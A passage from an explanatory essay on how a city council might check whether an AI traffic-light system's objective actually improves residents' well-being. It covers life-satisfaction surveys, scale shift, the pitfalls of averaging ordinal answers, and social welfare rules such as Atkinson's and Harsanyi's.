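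It is also unclear how much the extra questions add. Overall scores on the questionnaire correlated at 0.78 with life satisfaction, and Kapteyn and colleagues found that answers about whether one's activities are worthwhile did not separate from life evaluation. The extra questions may still be useful because different parts of well-being can move in different directions. For example, an AI tutor might increase accomplishment while reducing time with friends. Butler and Kern advise against condensing the profile into one score because that hides such differences. If the council follows this advice, it will need to decide in advance which parts must improve. How to combine areas of life is a separate problem.

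### Objective indicators

Injury counts, journey times and incomes don't depend on how people judge their lives, and clerks or sensors can often record them continuously. The closest measures in the Texas study were household income, with a retest figure of 0.96, and years of education, with 0.98, although the women reported both themselves.

Even a reliably recorded measure can take a long time to show a result. Harnwick's hospital records serious road injuries the same day, but they are rare. If the city normally has 40 a year, chance alone will often move the total by six in either direction, so a fall to 34 after the launch would be weak evidence of an improvement. Journey times would give a clear result within a week, but the council has already included them in the score that the system maximises, so using them for validation would mean checking the objective against itself.

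They also don't show whether anyone's life is better. Lucas reports that researchers on subjective well-being often complain that nobody has found an uncontroversial list of what should count, and that people weight the items differently. For example, a retired resident with plenty of time to get to the shops may not care that the bus is four minutes faster.

### Perceived harm and the dyadic theory

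Perceived harm needs to be measured separately because it is a judgement about a cause, whereas life satisfaction and feelings describe the person's own condition. A resident can be content with life and still believe that the traffic system is endangering children.

In Schein and Gray's theory of dyadic morality, the dyad is an intentional agent and a vulnerable victim, called the patient. They hold that an act seems immoral when it breaks a norm, arouses negative feelings and appears harmful, and that perceived harm is especially important. In one of their experiments, as Aliman and Kester summarise it, how quickly people called an act immoral predicted how quickly they called it harmful.

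Suppose the new timings in Harnwick make a blind woman wait four minutes at a crossing. Her neighbours may think a fault caused the wait, and so see damage but no agent. If they learn instead that the council reviewed the figures and decided four minutes was acceptable, they have someone to blame, and perceived harm will probably rise even though the wait is the same. It could rise further as people talk, since the theory includes a feedback loop in which discussion makes the harm look greater and judgements more extreme.

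Perceived harm can therefore jump in a day, after one newspaper story, without any change on the roads. It can also stay at zero while an invisible danger grows, such as worse air on a side street. If it were the only validation measure, a council could score better by keeping quiet. Used alongside the other measures, it can reveal injuries to a few people that an average would hide and give the council a reason to investigate. The survey should ask separately what happened, who suffered and who was responsible, so that the council can tell whether a rise in perceived harm reflects new damage or only new blame.

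### Concern, expected harm and experienced harm in 2026

Most surveys about AI do not make these distinctions for a particular system, but their results show how much the wording matters. In spring 2026, Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked adults whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited. A median of 40 per cent said it did across 18 high-income countries, compared with 31 per cent across 18 middle-income ones. Many others felt both concerned and excited.

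A median of 55 per cent in the high-income countries thought AI would lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, compared with 36 per cent in the middle-income countries. Expected job losses were generally higher in countries with a higher GDP per person, but concern had a much weaker link to GDP. This suggests that concern and expected harm are not the same thing.

For Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), pollsters put questions about both the future and the present to 5,119 American adults in February. Forty per cent expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years. (That this equals the median for concern in high-income countries is a coincidence, since the questions and the populations differ.) Only 31 per cent expected a negative effect on themselves. When the questions turned to what chatbots were already doing to them, far fewer reported harm:

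| Effect of chatbots on respondents' own | Helps | Hurts | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 8% | 5% | 36% |
| Relationships | 6% | 7% | 35% |
| Creativity | 21% | 11% | 17% |
| Productivity | 30% | 5% | 14% |

These are shares of all adults, about half of whom do not use chatbots. Among users, roughly one in ten reported harm to their happiness and one in seven reported harm to their relationships.

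The 40 per cent figure covers all AI over two decades and the 5 per cent figure covers chatbots now, so a council that treated them as measures of the same thing could be wrong by a factor of eight. The gap does not mean that Americans' fears are groundless. A translator who has lost work to software but never uses a chatbot could not be counted in the 5 per cent. People also cannot easily tell how chatbots have affected their happiness, because they do not know how happy they would have been without them.

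The people who fear a harm may also differ from those most exposed to it. Anthropic (2026), an AI company, published a survey of 51,993 Americans that YouGov conducted in late 2025. Fifty-six per cent worried about cognitive dependency, meaning that people lose the ability to think for themselves. Only about a fifth of the worried said that losing access to AI tomorrow would significantly disrupt their lives, compared with about a third of those who were not worried. The company has an interest in calling this fear "anticipatory", and its test is loose, since losing a useful tool is disruptive even for someone who thinks well without it. Worried people may also avoid AI because of their worry. Whatever the explanation, counting worried people is a poor way to measure dependency.

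For Harnwick, the practical approach is to ask residents about harm they have experienced, specifying a period and a cause. For example, the council could ask whether the new lights have put them or someone in their household in danger during the past month. Residents' concerns and expectations are also worth recording, and the council can do this before the launch, but they are not evidence of what the system has done.

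### What each theory of well-being accepts as evidence

Reliability statistics cannot settle which measure is right, because that depends partly on what well-being is, a question on which philosophers have long disagreed.

Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain. They would want feelings sampled through the day and weighted by duration, so net affect suits them best. Life satisfaction interests them only as evidence of how people feel. It is fair evidence, since Butler and Kern found a correlation of 0.76 between positive emotion and life satisfaction, although they measured both from people's general impressions, not from feelings sampled during the day.

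On preference accounts, a person's life goes well to the extent that they get what they want, or what they would want if they were well informed. The best evidence would then be residents' informed wishes and records of whether those wishes came true. Harnwick's pollster would have a stronger case on this view if the residents had lived under both timing plans before choosing between them. Life satisfaction is also some evidence, because people judge their lives by their own standards when they answer.

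Objective-list theorists believe certain goods, such as health, friendship and knowledge, make a life better even for someone who doesn't enjoy or want them. They would look at injuries and illness first and accept a flourishing scale as partial evidence.

If the crossing a retired man uses becomes much safer, but he never notices and would not have had an accident anyway, his answer to the life-satisfaction question stays the same. On a hedonist account he is no better off. On a preference account he is better off if he wanted a safe crossing, and on an objective list that includes safety he is better off whether or not he wanted one.

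The council can put off choosing between these theories if feelings, life satisfaction and injuries all improve, since each theory then has evidence in the system's favour. If the measures move in different directions, the council has to choose one theory, and it should say beforehand which.

### Adaptive preferences

The economist Amartya Sen objected that people who have long lived with deprivation may learn to want little and be content with it. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed the point with examples from India. In one village without a reliable supply of clean water, she met malnourished women who had not regarded their conditions as unhealthy until a government programme made them aware of it. Their discontent then rose, so the programme might have looked like a failure in a survey of life satisfaction.

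Adaptation to poor conditions is a serious problem for comparisons between groups. If residents of the northern estates expect bad transport and residents of the wealthy centre expect good transport, and both groups score 7, the council can't conclude that both are equally well served. The problem is less serious when the council compares the same people with and without the system, because low expectations affect both sides of the comparison and largely cancel out. Adaptation is also incomplete, as the strong link between income and life evaluation suggests.

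Satisfaction scores can miss a loss when the AI system itself changes what people expect. Users of an AI companion might become satisfied with fewer friends, and their scores would then stay stable over the year despite the loss. This is a reason to report at least one objective indicator, such as time spent with other people, alongside the survey answers. Using such an indicator again raises the question of who decides that someone's contentment doesn't count, and Nussbaum's list of basic capabilities is one proposed answer. A council can take a more modest approach and treat a conflict between contentment and circumstances as a reason to talk to the people concerned.

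### Rights and fairness

Average life satisfaction might rise even if Harnwick's system saves most drivers a minute by making the northern estates wait, or secretly tracks residents' phones. Residents who never learn about the tracking would have no reason to give a lower score.

Unfairness and violated rights often make people miserable eventually, so a long enough survey will often detect them, but it will miss secret tracking for as long as the tracking stays secret. Well-being is therefore only one thing that a society should want from an AI system, and the council should check legality and fair treatment separately. Aliman and Kester's formula already leaves room for this because it includes legal limits on actions. The council can also detect some unfairness by looking beyond the average survey score. The OECD recommends reporting how unequal the answers are and what share of people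 score 4 or lower.

### Is the validation measure the real objective?

If the council keeps an objective only when life satisfaction rises, life satisfaction seems to be its real goal. The residents' points about crossings and noise become a means to that goal, and the check confirms the council's own choice of measure. A critic could fairly ask why the city consulted residents at all.

Part of the charge is true, since well-being is the high-level goal of Aliman and Kester's method. But a test is not circular just because the objective serves a further goal. Doctors prescribe blood-pressure drugs to prevent strokes, and a trial that counts strokes is informative because a drug can lower blood pressure without preventing them. Similarly, Harnwick could meet its objective without improving well-being. The residents' points also remain useful for guiding the lights between surveys.

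This reply leaves two difficulties. First, if the council revises the weights every year and always keeps whatever raised the survey figure, it will gradually optimise that figure by hand, even though the software never sees it. A second measure that plays no part in the revisions would help reveal this. Second, the check assumes that life satisfaction is valuable. It can show whether safe crossings and quiet streets make residents more satisfied, but residents can establish whether satisfaction is what they most want from their city only by debating it among themselves. How much this circularity matters depends on what the council does when residents' choices conflict with satisfaction. The critic is right about Harnwick if the council overrules residents who knowingly chose safer crossings over satisfaction.

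## Comparing well-being scores over time

Average life satisfaction in Harnwick fell from 7.2 before the launch to 7.1 a year later. In a survey of 2,000 people, chance alone could explain that fall. Even if the council had surveyed enough residents to rule out chance, it would know only that residents were giving lower answers. To conclude that their lives had got worse, it would have to assume four things: both surveys asked the same question in the same way, residents used the 0 to 10 scale in the same way both times, the two groups of respondents were comparable, and the distances between answers are regular enough for an average to be meaningful.

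### How a change in scale use can look like a change in people's lives

Write a resident's answer as

R = a + b × W

where W is underlying well-being and R is the number the resident reports. The term *a* moves every answer up or down by the same amount, and *b* sets how far apart two answers are for a given difference in well-being. If *a* and *b* stay fixed, only a change in W can change R. But the survey records R alone. Setting *a* to 0 and *b* to 1 before the launch, here are four ways to get Harnwick's result:

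| What happened | W | a | b | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the launch | 7.2 | 0 | 1 | 7.2 |
| Lives got slightly worse | 7.1 | 0 | 1 | 7.1 |
| The whole scale moved | 7.2 | −0.1 | 1 | 7.1 |
| The scale stretched | 7.2 | 0 | 0.986 | 7.1 |
| Lives improved and the scale stretched more | 7.6 | 0 | 0.934 | 7.1 |

The last three are cases of scale shift, a change in how people use the scale without an equal change in how well their lives go. In *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*, Prati and Senik (2026) attribute it to changes in what people take the ends of the scale to mean. If the best life they can imagine gets better while the worst stays the same, each step on the scale represents a larger difference in well-being, and *b* falls. If this increases the distance between the ends by a tenth, someone who would have answered 8 answers 7.3. If both ends instead improve by two points,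 the same person answers 6.

Shifts of this kind may be as large as the effect Harnwick is looking for. Using a French survey from 2016 to 2023, Prati and Senik estimate that the scale either stretched by an average of 1.9 per cent a year or moved up by 0.12 points a year. Either change would lower Harnwick's score from 7.2 to about 7.1 in twelve months, even if nobody's life changed. The estimate depends on what people remember about their past satisfaction, which is open to dispute.

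If residents of a similar city without the system changed their use of the scale in the same way, comparing the two cities would remove most of the problem. The comparison would not help if the system itself changed how residents used the scale. Childbirth may have this effect on parents. In German data from the 1980s, reported life satisfaction fell by 0.15 points with the birth of a child. After Prati and Senik corrected for scale shift, it rose by 0.20 points if they assumed that the scale had stretched, and by a statistically uncertain 0.05 if they assumed that it had moved. An AI tutor that showed students how much they could learn might likewise lead them to report lower satisfaction even though it improved their lives.

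### Adaptation, comparison and stricter grading

Hedonic adaptation is the tendency of people's feelings to drift back towards their earlier level as they get used to new circumstances. Suppose the new lights take ten minutes off a nurse's drive, and she rates her well-being 7 before the launch, 8 in the first month and 7 again at the end of the year. The final 7 could mean that she has adapted and her well-being has returned to its earlier level, or that her scale has shifted and she would still be at 8 by her old standard but now grades more strictly.

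In adaptation, her standard, s, affects her well-being itself, so R = f(W(c, s)), where c is her circumstances and f is the way she turns well-being into an answer. In scale shift, her standard affects only how she reports her well-being, so R = f(W(c), s). Both produce the same answers, so no series of life-satisfaction scores can distinguish them, and both may be happening. They have opposite implications for the council, because the benefit has gone if she has adapted but remains if only her scale has shifted. A diary of her day would help. The U-index calculated from it depends only on whether her strongest feeling at a given time is negative, so it is less affected by a change in how she uses the numbers. If her drive is still calm in December, the benefit has probably lasted.

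The same ambiguity arises in research on disability. People who become disabled regain some of their reported satisfaction, but Prati and Senik find little support for the common claim that they regain all of it. Even the 1978 study usually cited for that claim found accident victims significantly less happy than a control group. Later research on spinal cord injuries compared patients' current ratings with their ratings of life before the accident and found substantial scale shift. Some of the apparent recovery may therefore be a change in what the numbers mean to the patients.

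People also judge their lives against other people's, and the group they compare themselves with can change. If Harnwick's system speeds up journeys in the centre first, residents of the northern estates may give lower scores even though their own journeys take no longer than before. They may resent falling behind, which is a real loss, or they may feel no worse but give a lower rating because they have learned that a better service is possible. If everybody's journey improves equally, comparison can hide part of the gain because nobody has moved ahead of their neighbours.

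### Changes in the survey and in who answers it

Switching surveys can change the average score even when well-being hasn't changed. The American series that Prati and Senik assembled uses the same question throughout, the Cantril ladder, which asks people to rate their lives between the worst and best possible. The average rose from 6.67 in 2005 to 7.18 in 2006, a jump five times the size of Harnwick's fall, but the series switches from one Gallup survey to another between those years. Prati and Senik warn against reading jumps at such breaks as progress, and they see no clear trend between breaks.

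Harnwick should therefore keep the same survey company, interview method and wording, and run both surveys at the same time of year. A January survey followed by a June one would mix the effect of the lights with the effect of summer. The questions also have to stay in the same order, so if the second questionnaire adds a page about the new traffic lights, that page should come after the question on life satisfaction.

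The council can question different residents each time or question the same people repeatedly, which is called a panel. A panel avoids differences caused by sampling different people, but the first interview may affect the answers in the second. For instance, people may become more candid, or get bored and choose the same number again. To check for this, the council can add some new people in the second round and compare their answers with those of similar residents who are answering again.

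The other problem is that people drop out. Prati and Senik surveyed 1,502 people in Britain in early 2023, and only about two thirds answered again a year later. Suppose that Harnwick loses a third of its panel, that those who leave had averaged 6.6, and that those who stay had averaged 7.5. The average in the first survey is 7.2. If nobody's score changes, the average in the second is 7.5, only because less satisfied people left. The council can avoid this error by comparing only the answers of people who took both surveys, who averaged 7.5 both times.

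That comparison fails if people leave the survey because of what the system did to them. Suppose the new timings send lorries past some residents' bedrooms. Those residents' average score falls from 6.6 to 6.0, and they are too tired or angry to fill in another form. The true average drops to 7.0, but the stayers' scores still show no change. Giving more weight to stayers who resemble the leavers in age, income and first answer helps only if their well-being also changed in the same way afterwards. Here it didn't, because the lorries don't pass the stayers' homes. The council would do better to spend money on finding some of the missing residents and asking them.

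### Bond and Lang's argument about averages

Even if the question, the respondents and their use of the scale all stay the same, an average treats the step from 2 to 3 as equal to the step from 8 to 9. The economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang (2019) argue in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* that without this assumption, the answers may not show whether average well-being rose or fell.

If everyone in Harnwick answers 5 before the launch, and a year later half answer 2 and half answer 9, the mean rises from 5 to 5.5. But the answers show only that a 9 is better than a 5 and a 5 is better than a 2. If well-being is the square root of the number on the form, the order stays the same, but the mean falls from √5 ≈ 2.24 to (√2 + √9)/2 ≈ 2.21. The gap from 2 to 5 is then slightly wider than the gap from 5 to 9, so the losses outweigh the gains.

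A reversal is possible here because the shares of low and high answers both grew. Everyone used to answer more than 2 and at most 5. Now half answer 2 or less, and the other half answer more than 5. A rise in the mean holds under every possible spacing of the answers only if the share of people at or below each number falls or stays the same. Bond and Lang think real data are unlikely ever to meet this condition. It fails, for example, when an AI system helps many people a little and hurts a few badly.

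Statisticians often try to avoid the problem by assuming that the well-being underlying the answers follows a bell curve. According to Bond and Lang, this settles the ranking only if the curve is equally wide in both years. Suppose well-being h has mean μ and standard deviation σ. If the true quantity is −e^(−2h), which gives extra weight to misery, its mean is −e^(−2μ + 2σ²). When μ rises from 0 to 0.1 and σ rises from 1 to 1.1, this mean falls from −7.4 to −9.2, even though the mean of h has risen. If the curve had become narrower, a transformation that gives extra weight to joy could have reversed the ranking.

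Assumptions about how happiness is distributed affect well-known results. A World Economic Forum article on this research (2014) ranks 57 countries by happiness. With a bell curve, the top five are Mexico, Trinidad and Tobago, Great Britain, Ghana and Colombia. With a curve that has a longer tail of very happy people, Guatemala and South Africa replace Great Britain and Colombia. Bond and Lang tested nine prominent areas of happiness research, and their tests rejected the conditions needed to rank mean happiness securely.

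### How uneven would the scale have to be?

In *Robust Ranking of Happiness Outcomes*, Chen, Oparina and colleagues (2019) propose comparing medians instead of means, because the person in the middle stays in the middle however one stretches the scale. Researchers may not have to redo their work, since *Analyzing Subjective Well-Being Data with Misclassification* (2019) points out that many of the estimates they report as means are actually medians. But a median doesn't reflect how large people's losses are, and in the example with 2s and 9s, one resident could move it from 2 to 9. A council worried about harm to a minority would lose much of the information it wants by relying on medians.

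Another answer accepts that reversals are possible and asks how oddly people would have to use the scale to produce one. Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, measure this with a number, C:

C = standard deviation of the gaps between neighbouring answers / largest possible standard deviation

C is 0 if all the gaps are equal and 1 if a single gap takes up the whole scale. On a scale from 0 to 10, the square root has a C of about 0.25.

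To estimate C, a survey asked 1,127 British and American adults to rate their lives and then place the eleven possible answers on a line, spaced as they had understood them. The average came out at 0.174, after excluding people who failed checks on attention and comprehension and correcting for half-hearted use of the sliders. About 36 per cent said they had wanted equal spacing, and values above 0.5 were rare. Three other methods gave mostly lower averages. In one, people rated their height on a 0 to 10 scale and then gave their actual height, which produced a C of about 0.14.

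They then reproduced 73 published papers on well-being, with more than 28,000 estimated effects. About 60 per cent of these effects could change sign if any spacing was allowed, but only about 25 per cent could if C stayed at or below 0.20. Almost none of the main results that were statistically significant at the 5 per cent level could be reversed at plausible values of C. Effects from natural experiments and policy reforms were also harder to reverse than others of equal statistical strength, which is encouraging for anyone evaluating an AI system in this way.

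This is a good reply to the claim that happiness data can show anything, but some results are still fragile. Their formula implies that the change from all 5s to 2s and 9s reverses at a C of only 0.04. The steps between 2 and 5 need only be 16 per cent wider than normal and those between 5 and 9 13 per cent narrower, which is well within ordinary use of the scale. Small effects that are barely significant are fragile too. Around 85 per cent of the main results with p-values between 0.01 and 0.05 could lose their significance at plausible values of C. Harnwick's council should therefore publish the share of residents at or below each answer in both years. If no two shares moved in opposite directions, uneven spacing can't reverse the result.

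The size of an effect is much less certain than its direction. On average across the studies that allowed the comparison, the ratio of unemployment's effect to income's effect varied between about 2 and 5 at plausible values of C. Harnwick could therefore be fairly confident that the new lights and a new clinic had both helped, but would have little basis for saying that the clinic helped twice as much.

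Bond originally also objected that people who give the same broad answer, such as "very happy", may differ in ways the survey can't detect (Purdue University, 2019). Kaiser and Lepinteur consider this a minor problem for life satisfaction, because they got nearly the same results from whole-number answers as from a continuous scale. Their work does not deal with scale shift, however. C describes the spacing of the answers at one time, and people could change *a* or *b* between surveys while keeping the gaps perfectly even.

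### Using fixed questions to detect differences in scale use

To detect a change in *a* or *b*, researchers need people to rate something that stays the same. One method is to ask everyone to rate the life of a fictional person described in a short vignette. *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being* (Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, 2023) uses a broader set of calibration questions, designed so that the right answer is objectively the same for everyone. If one person answers 6 and another answers 8, they presumably use the scale differently. Among about 3,350 workers on Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks, Benjamin and colleagues found substantial differences in scale use that correlated with demographic characteristics.

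Kaiser and Lepinteur, by contrast, found that people's characteristics explained very little of how unevenly they spaced the answers. The two findings are compatible, since a group can be generous graders and still space the numbers evenly. Generous grading is no problem in a panel as long as each person's *a* and *b* stay fixed, because *a* disappears when the council subtracts one answer from the next. It is a problem if Harnwick surveys different people each year and, say, many students move in. Goff (2022), in *Identifying causal effects with subjective ordinal outcomes*, studies what a comparison of average answers can still establish when people use the scale differently. (Whether one person's gain should count as much as another's is a separate, moral question.)

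Benjamin and colleagues compare people with one another, but a council could adapt the idea to compare years. The council would need at least two fixed descriptions because there are two unknowns, *a* and *b*. Suppose residents rate one fictional life at 4 and another at 8 before the launch, and the same two at 3.5 and 7.3 a year later. Then *b* is (7.3 − 3.5)/(8 − 4) = 0.95, and *a* is 3.5 − 0.95 × 4 = −0.3. On the old scale, Harnwick's 7.1 becomes (7.1 + 0.3)/0.95, or about 7.8, which is a rise of 0.6 even though the raw score fell by 0.1.

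Kaiser (2026), in comments on the method, lists four assumptions behind the correction. One is that people's uses of the scale differ only by shifts and stretches, as in the equation above. Another is that everyone perceives the calibration items alike. That assumption could easily fail in Harnwick, where a description that mentions a forty-minute commute may sound normal before the new lights and dreadful afterwards. In an evaluation for The Unjournal, which publishes reviews of research, Kaiser called the approach a major innovation but wanted more diverse and reliable samples.

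### Using remembered well-being

Prati and Senik use people's own past as the fixed point of comparison. If residents rate last year and this year in the same interview, they presumably use the same scale for both. The council can then compare the rating residents now give last year with the rating they gave at the time.

In 1959, Americans rated themselves at 6.58 on the ladder on average. In 1964, a new sample gave averages of 6.81 for the present and 5.92 for five years earlier. The two current scores suggest a rise of only 0.23 points, but people in 1964 thought they had gained 0.89. Faulty memory explains part of that difference. To estimate how much, Prati and Senik asked Americans to rate their lives and, two weeks later, to recall that rating, assuming that the scale people use would barely change in that time. People recalled ratings 0.12 points lower than those they had given. Correcting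 for this reduces the gain to 0.77 points. The current scores miss 0.54 points of that gain because the whole scale shifted.

The same method changes the results for two crises. In France, reported satisfaction in 2020 was among the highest on record despite the lockdowns, but the corrected figure fell. Ukrainians gave about the same average score in 2023 as in 2018, before the full-scale invasion, but the corrected average dropped by almost two points if the scale shrank. The corrected results are easier to believe than the raw ones. When the researchers asked Americans directly, 42 per cent also said their idea of the best possible life had risen over five years, and 20 per cent said it had fallen.

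The correction assumes that the average error in people's memories is the same however long ago the period was. The researchers support this with evidence that people misremembered their income equally after one year and after two, but people can look up their past income, unlike their past feelings. *Feeling Good or Feeling Better?* (Prati and Senik, 2022), an earlier paper by the same researchers, gives more reason to doubt the assumption. It found that happy people remember their lives as having improved more than they did, while unhappy people exaggerate how much theirs have worsened. If new traffic lights cheered people up, residents might remember the previous year as worse than it was, and the correction would overstate the benefit.

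The corrected scores match people's sense of whether life has got better more closely than the raw scores do, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.60 against 0.34. This is not strong evidence for the correction, because the corrected score already includes each person's memory of the previous year. Anyone who believes that life has improved will therefore tend to show an improvement on both the corrected score and the measure it is compared with.

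Even so, asking the extra questions takes little effort. Prati and Senik recommend asking people about their life satisfaction now, then immediately afterwards about their life satisfaction a year earlier, at the same time every year. They also recommend asking at least once about life satisfaction two weeks earlier, to estimate the memory error. Harnwick could report the raw and corrected changes together. If the two differ in direction, the council doesn't yet know whether life satisfaction rose or fell.

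### The Easterlin paradox

Over decades, these uncertainties become large enough to change the answer. The economist Richard Easterlin observed in 1974 that richer people report being happier than poorer people in the same country, but average happiness doesn't rise over the long run as a country grows richer. American income per person almost tripled between 1959 and 2008. The average score on the ladder was 6.58 in 1959 and 6.67 in 2005.

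Economists still disagree about the finding, and some, including Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers, reject it. Reported satisfaction has been flat in most developed countries and in fast-growing India and Bangladesh, but not in China or in Central and Eastern Europe. Bond and Lang argue that whether a paradox exists at all depends on whether happiness follows a bell curve or a skewed distribution.

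Easterlin's explanation is that people adapt to higher incomes and compare themselves with neighbours who are also getting richer. If he is right, the flat line is accurate and economic growth has not made people lastingly happier. If the cause is scale shift, people did become happier but also gave lower scores for the same level of happiness. If the scale stretched, Prati and Senik's correction more than doubles American life satisfaction over the period, to the equivalent of 17.2 on the 1959 scale, and if the whole scale moved, the correction roughly doubles it. They don't believe that satisfaction really doubled, and expect the truth to lie somewhere between the raw series, which assumes no scale shift, and the corrected one, which assumes no adaptation.

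If a council used an AI system for twenty years and residents' life satisfaction scores stayed the same, this would therefore be weak evidence that the objective had failed. A comparison over one or two years leaves less time for people to change how they use the scale, but it may end before residents have got used to the system, so a temporary rise could look like a lasting one.

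## Adding up well-being across people

Even if all residents used the answer scale in the same way every year, Harnwick's council would still have to combine thousands of answers into one judgment. Suppose five residents score 8, 7, 6, 5 and 3 before the launch and 10, 9, 7, 4 and 2 a year later, and the new lights caused every change. Three people gained, and the two who were already worst off lost. Whether the five are better off as a group depends on a *social welfare function*, a rule that turns the well-being of many people into one ranking or number. The mean is one such rule, and it is so familiar that people may use it without noticing that they have chosen a rule.

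### Why rankings are not enough

The council could hold a vote instead of using numbers, but a vote ignores how much each person gains or loses. The five residents would back the new lights by three to two. The margin would be the same if the two residents who lose out had dropped to 0, even though the mean would then have fallen from 5.8 to 5.2.

With three options, a vote may not produce a ranking. Suppose Harnwick has three districts of equal size and three timing plans, one safe, one fast and one quiet. The north ranks them safe, fast, quiet. The centre ranks them fast, quiet, safe, and the riverside ranks them quiet, safe, fast. Two of the three districts prefer safe to fast, two prefer fast to quiet, and two prefer quiet to safe. If the council holds the votes one pair at a time, whoever sets the order can pick the winner. For example, quiet wins if the council votes on safe and fast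 first, because safe beats fast and then loses to quiet, but safe wins if the first vote is between quiet and fast.

The Marquis de Condorcet described this cycle in 1785. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the trouble goes well beyond majority voting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out five conditions for a procedure that turns people's rankings into a social ranking:

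- It works whatever rankings people happen to have.
- It always produces a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the social ranking.
- There is no dictator, meaning a person whose strict preferences always prevail.
- The social ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.

When there are more than two options, no procedure meets all five.

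Arrow allowed only rankings as inputs because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. Amartya Sen later asked what happens if the procedure can use more information. Blackorby and Bossert (2004) explain in *Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-Being* that measuring how strongly each person prefers one option to another does not help on its own. If nothing connects one person's scale to another's, the council may stretch and shift each scale separately. Each resident has only two numbers for any pair of plans, and stretching and shifting can turn them into any other two numbers in the same order. The council can therefore use only who prefers which plan, so Arrow's result still holds.

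The solution is to compare well-being between people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, Sen argued that a planner may be justified in using measures of welfare that allow such comparisons. A council that averages life satisfaction already makes them, usually without noticing. Aliman and Kester's formula also makes them, by giving every resident weights that add up to 1.

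### Five residents under four rules

The rules that become available disagree about the five residents, and they need different kinds of comparison.

| Rule | Before | After | Verdict | What the council must be able to compare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5.80 | 6.40 | Better | The size of one person's gain and another's loss |
| Geometric mean | 5.50 | 5.50 | No change | Gains, losses and distance from a true zero |
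| Harmonic mean | 5.17 | 4.53 | Worse | Gains, losses and distance from a true zero |
| Minimum | 3 | 2 | Worse | Who is worse off than whom |

The geometric mean is the fifth root of the five scores multiplied together, and both products are 5,040. The harmonic mean is 5 divided by the sum of 1/score.

Taking the mean is only valid if a point represents the same amount of well-being for everyone. The winners gained five points in total and the losers lost two, so well-being would have fallen overall if a point represented more than two and a half times as much well-being for the losers as for the winners. A resident who always answers a point too high doesn't affect this comparison, because the error cancels out when their change in score is calculated.

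Ranking plans by the minimum, the well-being of the worst-off person, takes no account of the sizes of gains and losses, so it doesn't require measuring them. But it would rule out a plan that raised four residents by five points each and lowered the worst off by a tenth of a point. A refinement called leximin compares the worst-off people first and moves to the next worst off only if there is a tie.

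The economist Anthony Atkinson put these rules into one family in 1970, in work on income inequality. His formula gives the score that, if everyone had it, would be exactly as good as the actual spread of scores:

E(ε) = ((1/n) Σ xᵢ^(1−ε))^(1/(1−ε))

Here xᵢ is person i's score, n is the number of people, and ε is the inequality-aversion parameter. Setting ε to 0 gives the mean, and setting it to 2 gives the harmonic mean. At 1 the formula is undefined, but its limit is the geometric mean. As ε increases without bound, the result approaches the minimum score. A small gain for someone who scores x counts in proportion to 1/x^ε, so at ε = 1 a gain for the resident who scores 2 counts five times as much as the same gain for the one who scores 10. At ε = 2 it counts 25 times as much.

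Income has a natural zero, but it's much less clear that a life-satisfaction scale does. If the council had numbered the eleven answers from 1 to 11, the geometric mean would have risen from 6.55 to 6.67 instead of staying level. On a scale from 0 to 10, a single resident who answers 0 makes the geometric mean 0, whatever the others answer. Blackorby and Bossert describe another family, the Kolm-Pollak rules, which also favour the worse off but don't depend on where the numbering starts. They rank outcomes by −Σ e^(−γxᵢ), where a higher γ gives more weight to low scores. For the five residents, the change counts as an improvement when γ is below about 0.2 and as a worsening when it is above.

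There are two reasons to give low scores extra weight. First, going from 2 to 3 may improve a life more than going from 9 to 10, which is a claim about the answer scale. Second, even if the two improvements are equal, the one at the bottom may matter more because that person is worse off. Philosophers call this moral view prioritarianism. A council that has already corrected its scores for uneven spacing should choose ε on moral grounds alone, or it will count the spacing twice.

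The survey answers can't determine ε. Once they are in, a council can report the mean if it wants to keep the system or the harmonic mean if it wants to scrap it, and either calculation will be correct. The council should therefore choose the rule, along with the validation measure, before the data arrive. It can make the choice concrete by asking how many points someone at 8 should be willing to lose so that someone at 4 gains one. For small changes, the answer is one point at ε = 0, two at ε = 1 and four at ε = 2. Afterwards, it can publish the value of ε at which the verdict changes, which is 1 here, so that residents who prefer a different ε can see which verdict it gives.

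### Harsanyi's argument for a weighted sum

The economist John Harsanyi argued in 1955 that there is much less freedom in choosing the rule than this suggests. He considered choices between gambles, such as a timing plan with a 30 per cent chance of causing long delays, and relied on three premises:

1. Each person ranks gambles by expected utility, which is the utility of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability and added up.
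2. Society also ranks gambles by expected utility.
3. If every person is indifferent between two gambles, so is society.

Harsanyi proved that society's utility must then be a weighted sum of individual utilities, W = w₁u₁ + … + wₙuₙ, apart from a constant. By the third premise, society's utility can depend only on the individual utilities. Each person's expected utility and society's are linear in the probabilities, and only a weighted sum keeps society's utility linear. The premises don't make the weights equal. To justify equal weights, the council also needs a way to compare utilities between people and a commitment to treat people impartially.

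The main objection is to the second premise, and the economist Peter Diamond made it in 1967. If Harnwick can make only one of two identical streets quiet, the council has no reason to favour either, so it is indifferent between Elm Street and Mill Street. If it follows expected utility, it must also be indifferent between choosing Elm Street outright and tossing a coin. Yet the coin gives both streets a chance, and most people would probably call that fairer. A defender can reply that fairness belongs in the description of the outcome, since Mill Street's residents will resent being passed over without a draw. This keeps the formula, but the council then has to measure the resentment, and the reply will not satisfy someone who thinks the draw is fairer even if nobody resents its absence.

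The theorem also supports the ordinary mean less than it seems to. Harsanyi's utilities describe how people choose between gambles, and they need not match survey answers. If a resident's utility is the logarithm of her score, she is indifferent between a guaranteed 4 and an even chance of 2 or 8, although the gamble averages 5. Adding up logarithms ranks outcomes the same way as the geometric mean. So depending on how residents feel about risk, Harsanyi's sum could count the new lights as an improvement or as no change. Sen and the economist John Weymark argued more generally that numbers representing choices between gambles may not measure how well off people are.

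### How pairwise choices can miss the best average

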